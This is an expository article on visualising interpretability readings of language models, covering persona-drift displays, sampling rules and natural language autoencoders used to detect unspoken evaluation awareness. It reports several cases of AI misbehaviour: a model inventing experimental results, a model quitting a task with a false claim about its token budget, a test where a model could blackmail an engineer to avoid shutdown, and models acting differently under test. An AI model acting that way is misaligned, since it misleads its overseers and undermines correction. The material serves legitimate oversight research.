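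A grid of top-ranked words has a similar weakness, because every cell shows a word, even in the noisy early layers. Shading by probability helps by making unlikely words pale, whereas shading by rank gives every top-ranked word the same colour, whether its probability is 0.05 or 0.9. InTraVisTo also lets users shade cells by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probability is spread across words. Without a legend, readers couldn't tell whether a dark cell meant confidence or uncertainty.

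### Zero, red and green

Direction scores can be negative, so a designer also has to decide what zero looks like. Karny and colleagues use a version of rescaling that treats the two sides of zero separately:

scaled score = min(s / highest, 1) if s > 0

scaled score = min(s / lowest, 1) if s ≤ 0

Here "highest" and "lowest" are the extremes from their simulated conversations. A positive toxicity score counts as "toxic" and a negative one as "respectful", and each has its own scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, both raw scores were 0.5, with empathy ranging from −0.2 to 0.6 and toxicity from −2 to 2. Rescaling each whole range to 0–1 gave 0.875 for empathy and 0.625 for toxicity. Scaling the positive and negative sides separately gives 0.83 and 0.25, which makes the chatbot look much less toxic.

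The split version keeps a score of zero at zero, but it gives the two sides different units. With the same bounds, a raw change of 0.1 becomes 0.17 on the empathetic side and 0.5 on the unempathetic side, so a steady decline would appear to speed up threefold as it crossed zero. The label also flips from "empathetic" to "unempathetic" at zero, even though a score of zero doesn't mean the chatbot is neutral. A neutral band around zero, or around the score of an ordinary response, would prevent a tiny change from flipping the label to its opposite.

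The min(…, 1) in the formula caps scores at the simulated extremes. If a chatbot went further than any simulated conversation, its line would stay flat at the edge of the chart and hide any further movement when users would most want to see it.

Red and green can imply that a reading is good or bad. In the MIT display, green marks desirable traits such as empathetic and respectful, red marks potentially harmful ones such as toxic, sycophantic and romantic, and grey marks matters of style. Other tools use the same colours only as labels, such as green for attention in InTraVisTo and red for attention to other tokens in Semantic Pathway. The MIT display's judgements are sensible defaults for a general assistant, but they don't fit every conversation. A user may have asked for a romantic role-play, and warmth can be unwelcome in a chatbot that should be correcting someone. Many colour-blind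 people also confuse red and green, so the written trait names have to convey the same information.

### Thresholds, gaps and smoothing

Designers of flow graphs usually hide the weaker connections, either below a threshold or beyond a fixed number. Tufanov and colleagues use an adjustable threshold. Brunello and colleagues let users keep only the strongest few attention connections. Suppose one token has connections with strengths of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.03, and another has ten connections of 0.04 each. With a threshold of 0.05, the graph shows one connection for the first token and none for the second, though the second token's connections are stronger in total. If the graph keeps the top three for each token, it shows three for both.

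Tufanov and colleagues observe that the routes are wide for some predictions and narrow for others. Widths can be compared only at the same threshold, so a screenshot of a flow graph should include the threshold. To avoid clutter, Semantic Pathway draws only some of the layers, selected by how much the token's representation changes. This makes sense for finding the important steps, but it leaves out layers where little changes, so the path looks more eventful than the computation was.

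A blank cell can mean that the reading was zero, fell below a cut-off, or was never computed. The NLA demonstration avoids this ambiguity by showing only a prompt to the visitor in its panel until there is an explanation. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial with a lens for a small Qwen model, hides the first five layers by default because they are noisy. It also shows any rank beyond 999 as "999+", so words in 1,000th and 100,000th place look the same. Both choices are reasonable, and the tutorial explains them. A display without such a note could use hatching for missing cells and white for actual zeros.

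A line between two dots suggests that the value moved smoothly from one to the other, but a chart with one reading per turn has no readings in between. Dots alone would be more accurate, though the order of a long series would be harder to follow.

Smoothing makes a jagged line easier to read by averaging the readings at neighbouring tokens. Suppose the "spider" reading is 9 at "webs" and 0 at every other token in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. An average over three tokens, centred on each token, gives 3 at "spins", 3 at "webs" and 3 at "is". The peak loses two thirds of its height, and "spins" gets its reading entirely from a later word. Averaging only the current and earlier tokens would avoid that error, but the line would then lag behind the text.

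Karny and colleagues take each score from the last token before the reply instead of averaging over the previous context, because an average would lose some parts of the conversation or give them the wrong weight.

### Pieces of words

Models split many words into several tokens, and readers find the pieces distracting. A designer who joins them has to choose which piece's reading to show for the whole word. The last piece is a natural choice because the model has seen the full word only by then, but showing it alone can hide readings from earlier pieces. In the experiment where Claude did mental arithmetic while copying a sentence, it would have hidden the "nine" and "seven" that the lens gave at a token partway through "crookedly". Showing the highest reading avoids this loss but favours long words, because they have more pieces and so more chances of a high value.

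The same word can also correspond to different tokens, depending on whether a space comes before it. *The Jacobian lens* gives an example with the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). When a user tracks the word "automne" (autumn) with a leading space, the model's vocabulary splits it, and the heatmap follows only the first piece, " autom", whose best rank is 999. But after the apostrophe the model would write "automne" without a space, as a single token, and that token ranks fourth in the final output. A user who looked only at the tracked word's row would conclude that autumn never came up, although the row for the English word "autumn" reaches ninth place.

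The tutorial warns that the grid and the heatmap can disagree for this reason. A better design would track all common forms of a word together, with or without a leading space or capital letter, and show the best rank among them.

Some tokens aren't words. TokenScope makes spaces and line breaks visible when a user selects them. The NLA demonstration has a switch to hide or show special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn. Hiding them makes the text cleaner, but the model has activations at those positions too, and the position just before a reply can be one of the most informative.

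### What the model could know at each token

Position on a timeline matters because an activation can depend only on the text up to that point. Readers can easily misread the position by one token. In InTraVisTo's grid, each column starts with the input token at the bottom and ends with the prediction for the next token at the top. When the model writes "The capital city of Italy is Rome", "Rome" should therefore first appear at the top of the column for "is". A reader who thought each column described only the token at its bottom would misunderstand the whole top row.

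Colour can bring in information from later in the text. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examines voice models that listen and speak at the same time. In its heatmaps, each cell contains the top word from the logit lens, but the colour shows the probability of the token that the model eventually produced, which may be different. Researchers can quickly see how early the eventual output became likely, but a casual reader would probably take a dark cell to mean that the model was confident about the word printed in it.

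The same paper also has a table with separate columns for the current word, the decoded words and the word that actually came next. In a user's question about pros and cons, the lens gives "why", "how" and "personal" after "explain", but the next word is "their". After "and", it gives "con" and "cons", and the next word is "cons". Readers can see whether the decoded words match the next word, and the decoded words don't depend on later text.

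Semantic Pathway shows how a layout can mislead even its designers. Its comparison mode draws the path of an earlier token twice, once for each of two generated tokens. In one example, the path of "of" differs between the predictions of "water" and "for". In GPT-2, later text can't affect the activation at "of", so recomputing it should give the same numbers. Singh and Mueller nevertheless attribute the difference to the model recomputing its states as the text grows.

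A more likely cause is t-SNE, which Singh and Mueller use to reduce the 768 numbers in each activation to two coordinates. t-SNE positions each point relative to the others in the set, so the same activation can land somewhere else when the set changes. This would also explain why they saw paths diverge when the attention arcs were nearly identical. They caution that t-SNE can distort distances and that users should interpret the paths only qualitatively.

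### A shared axis or a link

No single layout is enough to answer all the questions in the table, so most tools combine several. The simplest way is to stack them on a common axis. *Agent ATO* (2026) does this for logs of AI coding agents, which record the agents' actions rather than their activations. It plots token usage against the same sequence of steps as the timeline, so a user who notices a spike can see whether it came from a long response or a large tool result.

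Views that don't share an axis need links between them. In the viewer for the Jacobian lens, selecting a cell shows the full list across layers at that position and the full list across positions at that layer. Singh and Mueller were concerned that links could disorient people. When a user selects a new output token in Semantic Pathway, the set of influential earlier tokens changes, so the tool keeps the remaining tokens in their original order and preserves earlier highlights.

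### The MIT conversation display

Karny and colleagues designed their display for people without technical training. It looks like an ordinary chat window with a panel on the left. They argue that no single chart can show both the chatbot's current behaviour and its history, because an easy-to-read snapshot leaves out the past, and a chart of the past is hard to read as an overall profile. They therefore use two charts, with cues to connect them. Neuronpedia lists the Drift Calibrator, its collaboration with the same lab, as "UI Research" among releases that are mostly tools and data for specialists.

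The upper chart is a sunburst, a circular diagram with two rings. The inner ring contains the green, red and grey categories. In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre as its score rises. Each of the six traits has two poles, which makes twelve possible wedges. Opposite poles mirror each other across the vertical axis, so "toxic" sits across from "respectful". Hovering over a wedge shows the trait's name, a short description, its category, percentage and opposite. The researchers limited the display to six traits to avoid overwhelming people.

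They chose a circle over a bar chart because a list gives more prominence to whichever trait is at the top. The outline also forms a "shape" for the chatbot's personality that users can take in at a glance. However, people may judge a wedge by its area, which grows faster than its length. If the outer ring starts one unit from the centre and a full score extends another unit, a score of 1 covers 2.4 times the area of a score of 0.5. Users can correct this impression by reading the percentages, which appear only when they hover.

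The lower chart, the drift panel, shows the history of one trait. Its horizontal axis runs from one pole of the trait to the other, for example from sycophantic to honest. Each turn adds a dot at the bottom, joined by a line to the previous dot, so a user can tell whether the trait is drifting steadily, swinging back and forth or changing suddenly. Clicking a wedge in the sunburst switches the panel to that trait. Clicking an earlier dot restores the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the message.

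The cues are meant to counter change blindness, people's tendency to miss even large changes in a scene when their attention is elsewhere. One message can shift several traits, and both charts and the chat update at once, so a large shift in one trait is easy to overlook. After each turn, the drift panel switches to the trait whose score has changed most since the previous turn, and the label "Behavioral Swing" appears with the trait's name beneath the user's message. The message's border, the newest dot in the drift panel and the trait's wedge in the sunburst all pulse lightly.

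The researchers hoped that people would learn from these moments how their own messages affect the chatbot. Their example is a user who writes about feeling lonely and sees the romantic score rise. The cue suggests that the user's latest message caused the rise, but the interface takes each score at the end of a user's message, so the chatbot's previous reply also falls between the two readings. The chatbot may have become romantic in that reply, with the new message adding little.

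A cue for one trait draws attention away from the other five. Suppose that sycophancy rises by 0.05 per turn for ten turns, from 0.1 to 0.6, while empathy alternates between 0.3 and 0.5. Empathy changes by 0.2 every turn, so every cue is about empathy. A user watching sycophancy in the drift panel would also have to switch the panel back after each message. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the cues compare only the two most recent turns, and they suggest describing changes over the whole conversation.

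The rule also favours traits whose scores move easily. Sycophancy scores moved far less than empathy scores in the researchers' simulations, so sycophancy would rarely have the largest change, even if the small movements in its score reflected real changes in behaviour. Dividing each change by the typical change for that trait would make the comparison fairer, but would also amplify noise in the less responsive scores.

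As described, the rule also sets no minimum size for a change, so a turn where hardly anything changed still produces a "Behavioral Swing". Adding a minimum would fix this, and a second cue for the largest change since the start of the conversation would catch slow drift. It is still unclear whether the existing cues help or distract, because Karny and colleagues tested them only together with the sunburst and the drift panel.

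## Sampling and summarising long transcripts

A direction score takes one short calculation, so the MIT display can easily cover every turn of a conversation. Generated explanations take far more computation. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would therefore take five million generated tokens. The researchers call full coverage impractical beyond roughly this length, and many of the transcripts in Anthropic's audits are longer.

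Cheaper computing would solve only part of the problem, because somebody still has to read the result. Five million tokens is roughly 3.75 million words, which would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In practice, researchers explain a small sample of tokens and condense the explanations into a percentage, a line or a few excerpts.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

Random sampling gives every token the same chance of selection, so researchers can use it to estimate how much of a transcript has some property. However, it covers the transcript unevenly. If they pick 50 tokens at random from a 5,000-token response, the gaps between them average about 100 tokens, but the longest is typically around 440. Long turns also get most of the samples, so a one-line reply at a decisive moment may get none.

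Reading every 100th token guarantees a reading in any passage of 100 tokens or more, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the text is repetitive. In a log whose lines are all 20 tokens long, every 100th token falls at the same place in a line, so all the explanations might be about dates. Picking one random token from each block of 100 avoids this and still keeps every gap below 200 tokens.

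Another option is to read the same place in every turn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report that accompanied the model, describes taking an explanation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each reply. The model often stores information there about what it will write. This takes little compute and makes turns comparable, but it leaves out anything that happens within a turn. If the model began, halfway through a long reply, to represent the conversation as a test, the earliest sign would appear at the colon before the next reply.

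Researchers can also score every transcript with a method that needs little compute, then examine the ones it flags. During most of the later training of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran direction scores, which it calls probes, on every transcript. According to the model's system card (2026), a Claude-based investigator then examined the most concerning transcripts with an NLA. In one of them, the user had asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, and the model gave up after a single tool call. A probe for violated instructions flagged the transcript, and the NLA's explanations mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Random sampling would be very unlikely to find a case like this among so many transcripts.

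Selecting transcripts by a low-compute reading hides every transcript on which that reading is low. Anthropic compared ordinary coding sessions with test scenarios built from real ones. The probes for evaluation awareness gave similar scores to both, while the NLA explanations mentioned evaluation much more often in the test scenarios. A filter based on those probes would have skipped many transcripts that the NLA would have flagged. The explanations may be wrong about some of these transcripts, but reviewers would not have had the chance to check.

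Hand-picked excerpts are the easiest to read but the least useful for judging frequency. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic started with transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Claude sorted the findings into patterns and people reviewed them. The card lists ten patterns, without rates, and illustrates two. In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". The model had no tools for running code, and the NLA explanations at those tokens described an invented experiment. The example is convincing partly because readers can confirm from the transcript that no run took place. They can't learn from it how often the model invents results, or how often an NLA describes real results as invented.

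### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A model shows unspoken evaluation awareness when it represents that it is being tested without saying so. This matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use Python type hints (notes about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in contexts that looked like tests. They resampled the models' written reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. The gap in type-hint use between test-like and other contexts was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

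Counting spoken suspicions can therefore miss a lot. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt them to misbehave and found almost no spoken awareness in most of them. By contrast, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes Anthropic in November 2026 as saying that its newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, express suspicion of being evaluated more often than any of its other recent models.

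Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls (its commands to other software), and generated an explanation for each token. Another language model, the grader, then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged the transcript if the grader judged that any of the 50 did.

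The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness because it names a benchmark, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, which is good evidence that the grader interprets explanations as the researchers do but no evidence that the explanations are true.

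The researchers applied the method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and nine of capability. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. Claude mentioned it in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

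For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on real use. It flagged less than 1% of transcripts from Claude.ai users who had agreed to share their data, and 2 of 50 (4%) internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have described the topic correctly. The researchers treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 sessions, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation is hard to distinguish from ordinary coding. The 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is well above that range.

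In the only evaluation with substantial spoken awareness of being tested, Claude mentioned the possibility of a test more often than the NLA method detected it. The scenario has Claude learn that Kyle, an engineer who is about to shut it down, is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. The researchers point out that the responses run to thousands of tokens and the spoken suspicion is a small part of them, so 50 random tokens can easily miss it. But they also found that explanations of tokens right next to the spoken suspicion did not mention it, so a larger sample would fix only part of the problem.

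Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. On six evaluations, the rate of flagged transcripts rose when they added a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rates fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

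These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they don't establish what any single percentage means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is relative and that they haven't shown it to be calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary.

### The arithmetic of an any-of-50 rule

Suppose the method wrongly marks each explanation of a clean transcript as positive with probability p, independently of the others. All 50 explanations are negative with probability (1 − p)^50, so the chance of flagging the clean transcript is

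1 − (1 − p)^50

This comes to 4.9% if p is 0.1%, and 39.5% if p is 1%. A method that is correct on 99% of individual explanations therefore still flags about two in five transcripts that contain nothing of interest.

The same formula gives the chance of missing something real. A 30-token remark fills 1% of a 3,000-token response, so each randomly sampled token has a 99% chance of falling outside it, and a sample of 50 misses it entirely 60.5% of the time. In a 600-token response, the same remark would fill 5%, and the sample would miss it only 7.7% of the time.

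Changing the rule reduces one error but increases the other. The last two columns of the table below assume that the method recognises every sampled token in the passage and makes no errors elsewhere.

| Rule | Clean transcripts flagged, 0.1% error per token | Clean transcripts flagged, 1% error per token | Passage filling 1% missed | Passage filling 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
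| At least 2 of 50 | 0.1% | 8.9% | 91.1% | 3.4% |
| Any of 300 | 25.9% | 95.1% | 4.9% | Under 0.1% |

Taking more samples makes the any-token rule more likely to find short passages, but also much more likely to flag clean transcripts. Percentages from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and grader.

The grader's false positive rate can't be determined from its 97% agreement with the researchers. If the other 3% were all false positives on clean text, spread evenly, the rule would flag 78% of clean transcripts. It flagged 4% of the 50 Claude Code control sessions, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.08% per explanation. These sessions are better evidence of that rate than the 186 hand-graded explanations.

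Errors in real transcripts are unlikely to be independent. In a conversation about designing evaluations, the method could wrongly mark dozens of tokens as positive for the same reason. If every explanation were wrong in 1% of clean transcripts and none were wrong in the rest, the average error rate per explanation would still be 1%, but the rule would flag 1% of clean transcripts instead of 39.5%. The formula shows how fast errors can accumulate, but measuring the actual rate of false flags requires a control on similar text.

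The calculation for missed passages is more robust because it only requires the tokens to be chosen at random. But it is optimistic in another way, because it assumes that the explanation at every token in the passage mentions the test. If only half of them do, the chance of missing the passage rises from 60.5% to 78%. The blackmail results suggest that the chance is even higher for some passages.

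### Shares, maxima and units

Anthropic later stopped using the any-of-50 rule for evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5, it sampled 300 tokens per transcript and reported the share whose explanations showed awareness. This share doesn't tend to rise with sample size, but a larger sample estimates it more precisely. If the true share is 10%, the estimate is typically off by about four percentage points with 50 tokens and by less than two with 300.

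The percentage of positive tokens doesn't show where they occur. Fifteen out of 300 could all come from one paragraph in which the model works out that the scenario is fake, or they could be scattered across the whole transcript because of a faint association. A designer can distinguish these cases by marking the positive tokens on the timeline next to the percentage.

For its probes, Anthropic took the highest score among the same 300 tokens. A maximum captures brief peaks, but it tends to increase with sample size, as results under the any-token rule do. The highest of 50 purely random readings is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.9 for the highest of 300. Anthropic therefore expressed each maximum relative to the scores of real Claude Code sessions.

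The two measures agreed only weakly. Both gave higher values for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, which suggests that they track something real. Anthropic suggests that the measures may disagree because evaluation awareness has several aspects, or because some of the measurements are noisy or biased. Until somebody settles this, a single line labelled "evaluation awareness" would hide an important choice of method.

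In a related measurement, Anthropic tested whether the model represents a grader during its training. It kept the 50 random tokens but added a second pass, in which another instance of Claude looked at the positive explanations, the nearby text and a summary of the task before judging the transcript. This second pass could have cleared the two sessions about designing evaluations, but it can't recover a passage that the 50 tokens missed.

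The unit of counting can change a result as much as the rule does. In the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic read one token before each reply, 7.6% of turns showed evaluation awareness, spoken or unspoken. In the same tests, 28.7% of conversations showed unspoken awareness in at least one turn, and a majority of full investigations, which can include several conversations, showed some. Anthropic notes that the last figure may partly reflect "debrief" conversations that discuss evaluation openly.

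All three figures come from the same readings, and a headline could use any of them. The control counted turns, and about 0.3% were positive (7 of about 2,700 in real coding sessions). The 28.7% counts whole sessions, so the two percentages shouldn't be compared. The seven positive turns came from at most 7 of the 465 control sessions, so the comparable figure for the control is at most 1.5%.

### What a smoothed line shows: the language-switching case

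Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They searched the NLA explanations for names of languages and plotted how often the explanations mentioned the language the model eventually switched to over the course of the transcript. They plotted mentions of other foreign languages as a second line and smoothed both lines with a weighted average over windows of 5% of the transcript's length.

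The plot shows a pattern that would be hard to see by reading explanations one at a time. The explanations kept mentioning the eventual language well before the model wrote a word in it, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero. If the NLA had been inserting foreign languages at random, mentions of the other languages should have risen too. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside responses left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is one of the best examples of a timeline of explanations leading to a discovery that people could confirm without it.

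The smoothed line is less useful for finding where the pattern starts. In the Russian example, the word "vodka" in the prompt was an obvious possible cause. On a 2,000-token transcript, a 5% window covers 100 tokens, so a centred average could begin to rise up to 50 tokens before the first mention of Russian. A reader couldn't tell from the line whether the mentions began before or after "vodka". The researchers could tell from the individual explanations, which mentioned Russian before that word. They also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

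The smoothing window depends on the length of the transcript, so equally wide bumps can represent different amounts of text. The window covers 20 tokens in a 400-token transcript and 500 in a 10,000-token one. A designer could print the window's width in tokens and draw the unsmoothed mentions as small ticks under the line.

Searching for words can also miscount mentions of Russian. It would count "The user is not Russian" but miss "Cyrillic script expected next". More importantly, all five transcripts ended in a switch, so the plot doesn't show how often explanations mention Russian when the model goes on to answer in English. Without that baseline, readers can't judge how well the line would predict a switch. Lines from similar prompts with normal English answers would supply it.

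### What a summary should state

Readers can interpret a percentage or plotted line only if they know how many tokens the researchers sampled and which ones were eligible. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic counted only tokens from the model's own turns, and reports that measured awareness was even higher in user messages and system prompts. It also included tool calls, which the researchers had left out for Opus 4.6. These choices would make the two sets of results differ even if the models were identical.

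The reader also needs the rule used to turn explanations into a result, and a baseline that applies the same rule, sample size and unit to comparable text. According to Anthropic's summary of the SWE-bench Verified result, NLAs indicate that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems. A more exact caption would be: "In 26% of transcripts, a grader found a reference to evaluation in at least one of 50 explanations of random response tokens. The same rule flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. We did not sample tool calls." With this longer caption, readers are less likely to mistake 26% for the strength of a belief.

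Finally, the timeline should show the gaps between sampled tokens, for example with a tick at each sampled token and hatching everywhere else. A flagged transcript should link to the explanations that triggered the flag, because a reader who opened the two Claude Code sessions could quickly see that they were about designing evaluations.

If a transcript has no flags, its summary should state what the sample could have missed. At least one of 50 random tokens has a 95% chance of landing in a passage only if the passage fills at least 5.8% of the response, which is 290 tokens out of 5,000. Sampling 300 tokens lowers that minimum to about 1%, or 50 tokens. The data from the smaller sample can support "No awareness found in 50 sampled tokens; passages under 290 tokens may have been missed", but not "no evaluation awareness".

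## Explanations written by a model: how they are produced and why they err

A count of explanations that mention a test is only as reliable as the explanations. The training of the model that writes them accounts for much of what they get right, and for inventions such as the white jacket in the explanation of a rhyme about a carrot.

### From activation to text and back

In an NLA, the verbalizer writes the explanation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. Both start as copies of the model under study, called the target model.

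The verbalizer always gets the same prompt, an instruction to act as a researcher and write four or five snippets of text describing an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. A language model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, without access to the text that the target model was processing. The constant has to be fairly large, possibly because a small activation would change too much in the verbalizer's early layers before reaching the layers that can interpret it.

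The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a learned map converts its state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared error of this estimate:

L = E_h E_z ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is an explanation that the verbalizer samples for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h. The error for one explanation is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding entries of h and R(z), and L is the average error over many activations and explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction affects the error.

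The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer needs a different method because it outputs words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts as numbers can. It learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the verbalizer writes two explanations, which the reconstructor turns into (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 and 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8, so training favours the first explanation. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial version, which helps keep the text readable.

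### A warm start from another model's guesses

Unmodified copies of the target model are a poor starting point. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both parts a warm start, which is a round of ordinary training on example explanations.

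Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those examples without access to any activations. It received snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and a prompt asking for the features that would be most important to a language model's prediction of what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce Opus's summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. One snippet, about arrests at the Korean royal court in 1519, breaks off partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Opus wrote that the title had to be completed, that the style was a formal historical chronicle, and that dialogue about the accused man's fate was likely to follow. These comments are sensible given the text, but they are guesses about a model's internal state.

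The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" by asking Opus to imagine what a model is "thinking about" instead of just summarising the text. They expect this to introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit the problem, they used mostly ordinary documents for the warm start, because in a chat Opus might also speculate about the assistant's motives.

The style of the summaries persists through the later training. Explanations from the Claude NLAs come in short paragraphs with topic headings. The open NLAs that Anthropic trained, which run on Neuronpedia, write three paragraphs, and Lin and Chanin noticed that the last one is about the token itself. This order, from general context to the current word, probably comes from the warm-start prompt, which requires the final item to describe the very end of the text. A reader could easily mistake it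 for the way the target model organises its information.

It would be more serious if the content of the guesses persisted too. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested this on the open model Qwen2.5-7B by tampering with the summaries. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer reliably repeated it after the warm start, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, mentions fell to 9% of explanations within 100 rounds and 0.6% within 200. The explanations have a length limit, and words about Carthage use up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

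They then had Claude write summaries in which every statement was supposed to be false. The NLA trained from these summaries reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, almost as good as the 0.70 from a normal warm start. But only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. Training had removed content that didn't help reconstruction, but most of the false content remained.

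Zhang and Turner suggest that a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude's false summaries still quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and an NLA that they trained on only the final paragraph of each summary reached 0.67. If the words about the last token are enough for a good reconstruction, training does little to make the other paragraphs true. They used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably more accurate than theirs. Still, a reader of a timeline cannot tell which parts of an explanation are left over from the warm start.

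### Activation oracles and leading questions

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from texts for which they already know the answer. In one training example, a user asks an assistant to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes.

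Oracles are convenient when someone already knows what to look for, because an NLA's explanation may never mention it. But an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can answer yes because the question itself makes that plausible. In Anthropic's language-switching transcripts, the NLA explanations began to mention Russian before anyone had asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such unprompted mentions are stronger evidence, and that it's hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same discovery.

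Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question changed the scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test on models that deliberately answer badly for safety reasons, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" leaves the reason open, while "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" nearly states it. When the query was about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about a brand name that users had chosen to be memorable. Some oracles that had earlier been trained heavily to reproduce text instead ignored the question and tried to recite the preceding words. The training used a single narrow set of questions, so a better training method would probably reduce both problems.

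An NLA also receives cues, because the warm start teaches its verbalizer what kinds of things an explanation should contain. Its prompt never changes, so the prompt can't cue Russian for one transcript and deception for the next.

### Right theme, wrong source

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on a passage about Korean historical records. The explanations got the theme right, but one wrongly described the text as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the official annals of the Joseon dynasty, which the passage doesn't mention. When NLAs err, they tend to get the topic right and the specifics wrong. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 NLA was accurate on 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about finer details.

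The verbalizer's own knowledge is one likely cause. It is a language model trained on text about Korean history, and the annals are the best-known record of the dynasty, so it could supply the title from an activation that carried only "Joseon" and "historical records".

The verbalizer can also make inferences that the activation doesn't contain. It could conclude from signs of a king, a date and a formal style that the passage is an extract from the annals, even though the target model had not concluded this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility. A direction score is less prone to this problem because it is a single dot product, with little capacity to add anything.

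The inherited style probably makes both problems worse. The warm-start prompt invited Opus to include specific examples from the text, which it could do accurately because it had the text. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style, but it works from an activation that may hold only the gist, so it may have to make up a name where Opus would have copied one.

A more charitable interpretation is that the target model's activations did represent the annals. Anthropic's Jacobian lens gave "whale" and "submarine" after the word "shark", presumably because the model had activated related concepts. A verbalizer that reported such an association as a quotation would be wrong about the text but partly right about the activation. Researchers calculate most published error rates by comparing claims with the text, because they can check it, so these rates probably overstate how often explanations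 are wrong about the activation. The rates also don't directly measure the accuracy of claims such as "the model is planning to deceive the user", which no text can confirm or refute.

### Whose knowledge is it?

In interpretability research, privileged information is what people can learn by inspecting a model's internals but not from its input and output. Li and colleagues' *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether verbalizers provide any. It covers two methods that predate NLAs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much like an activation oracle. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has had no special training.

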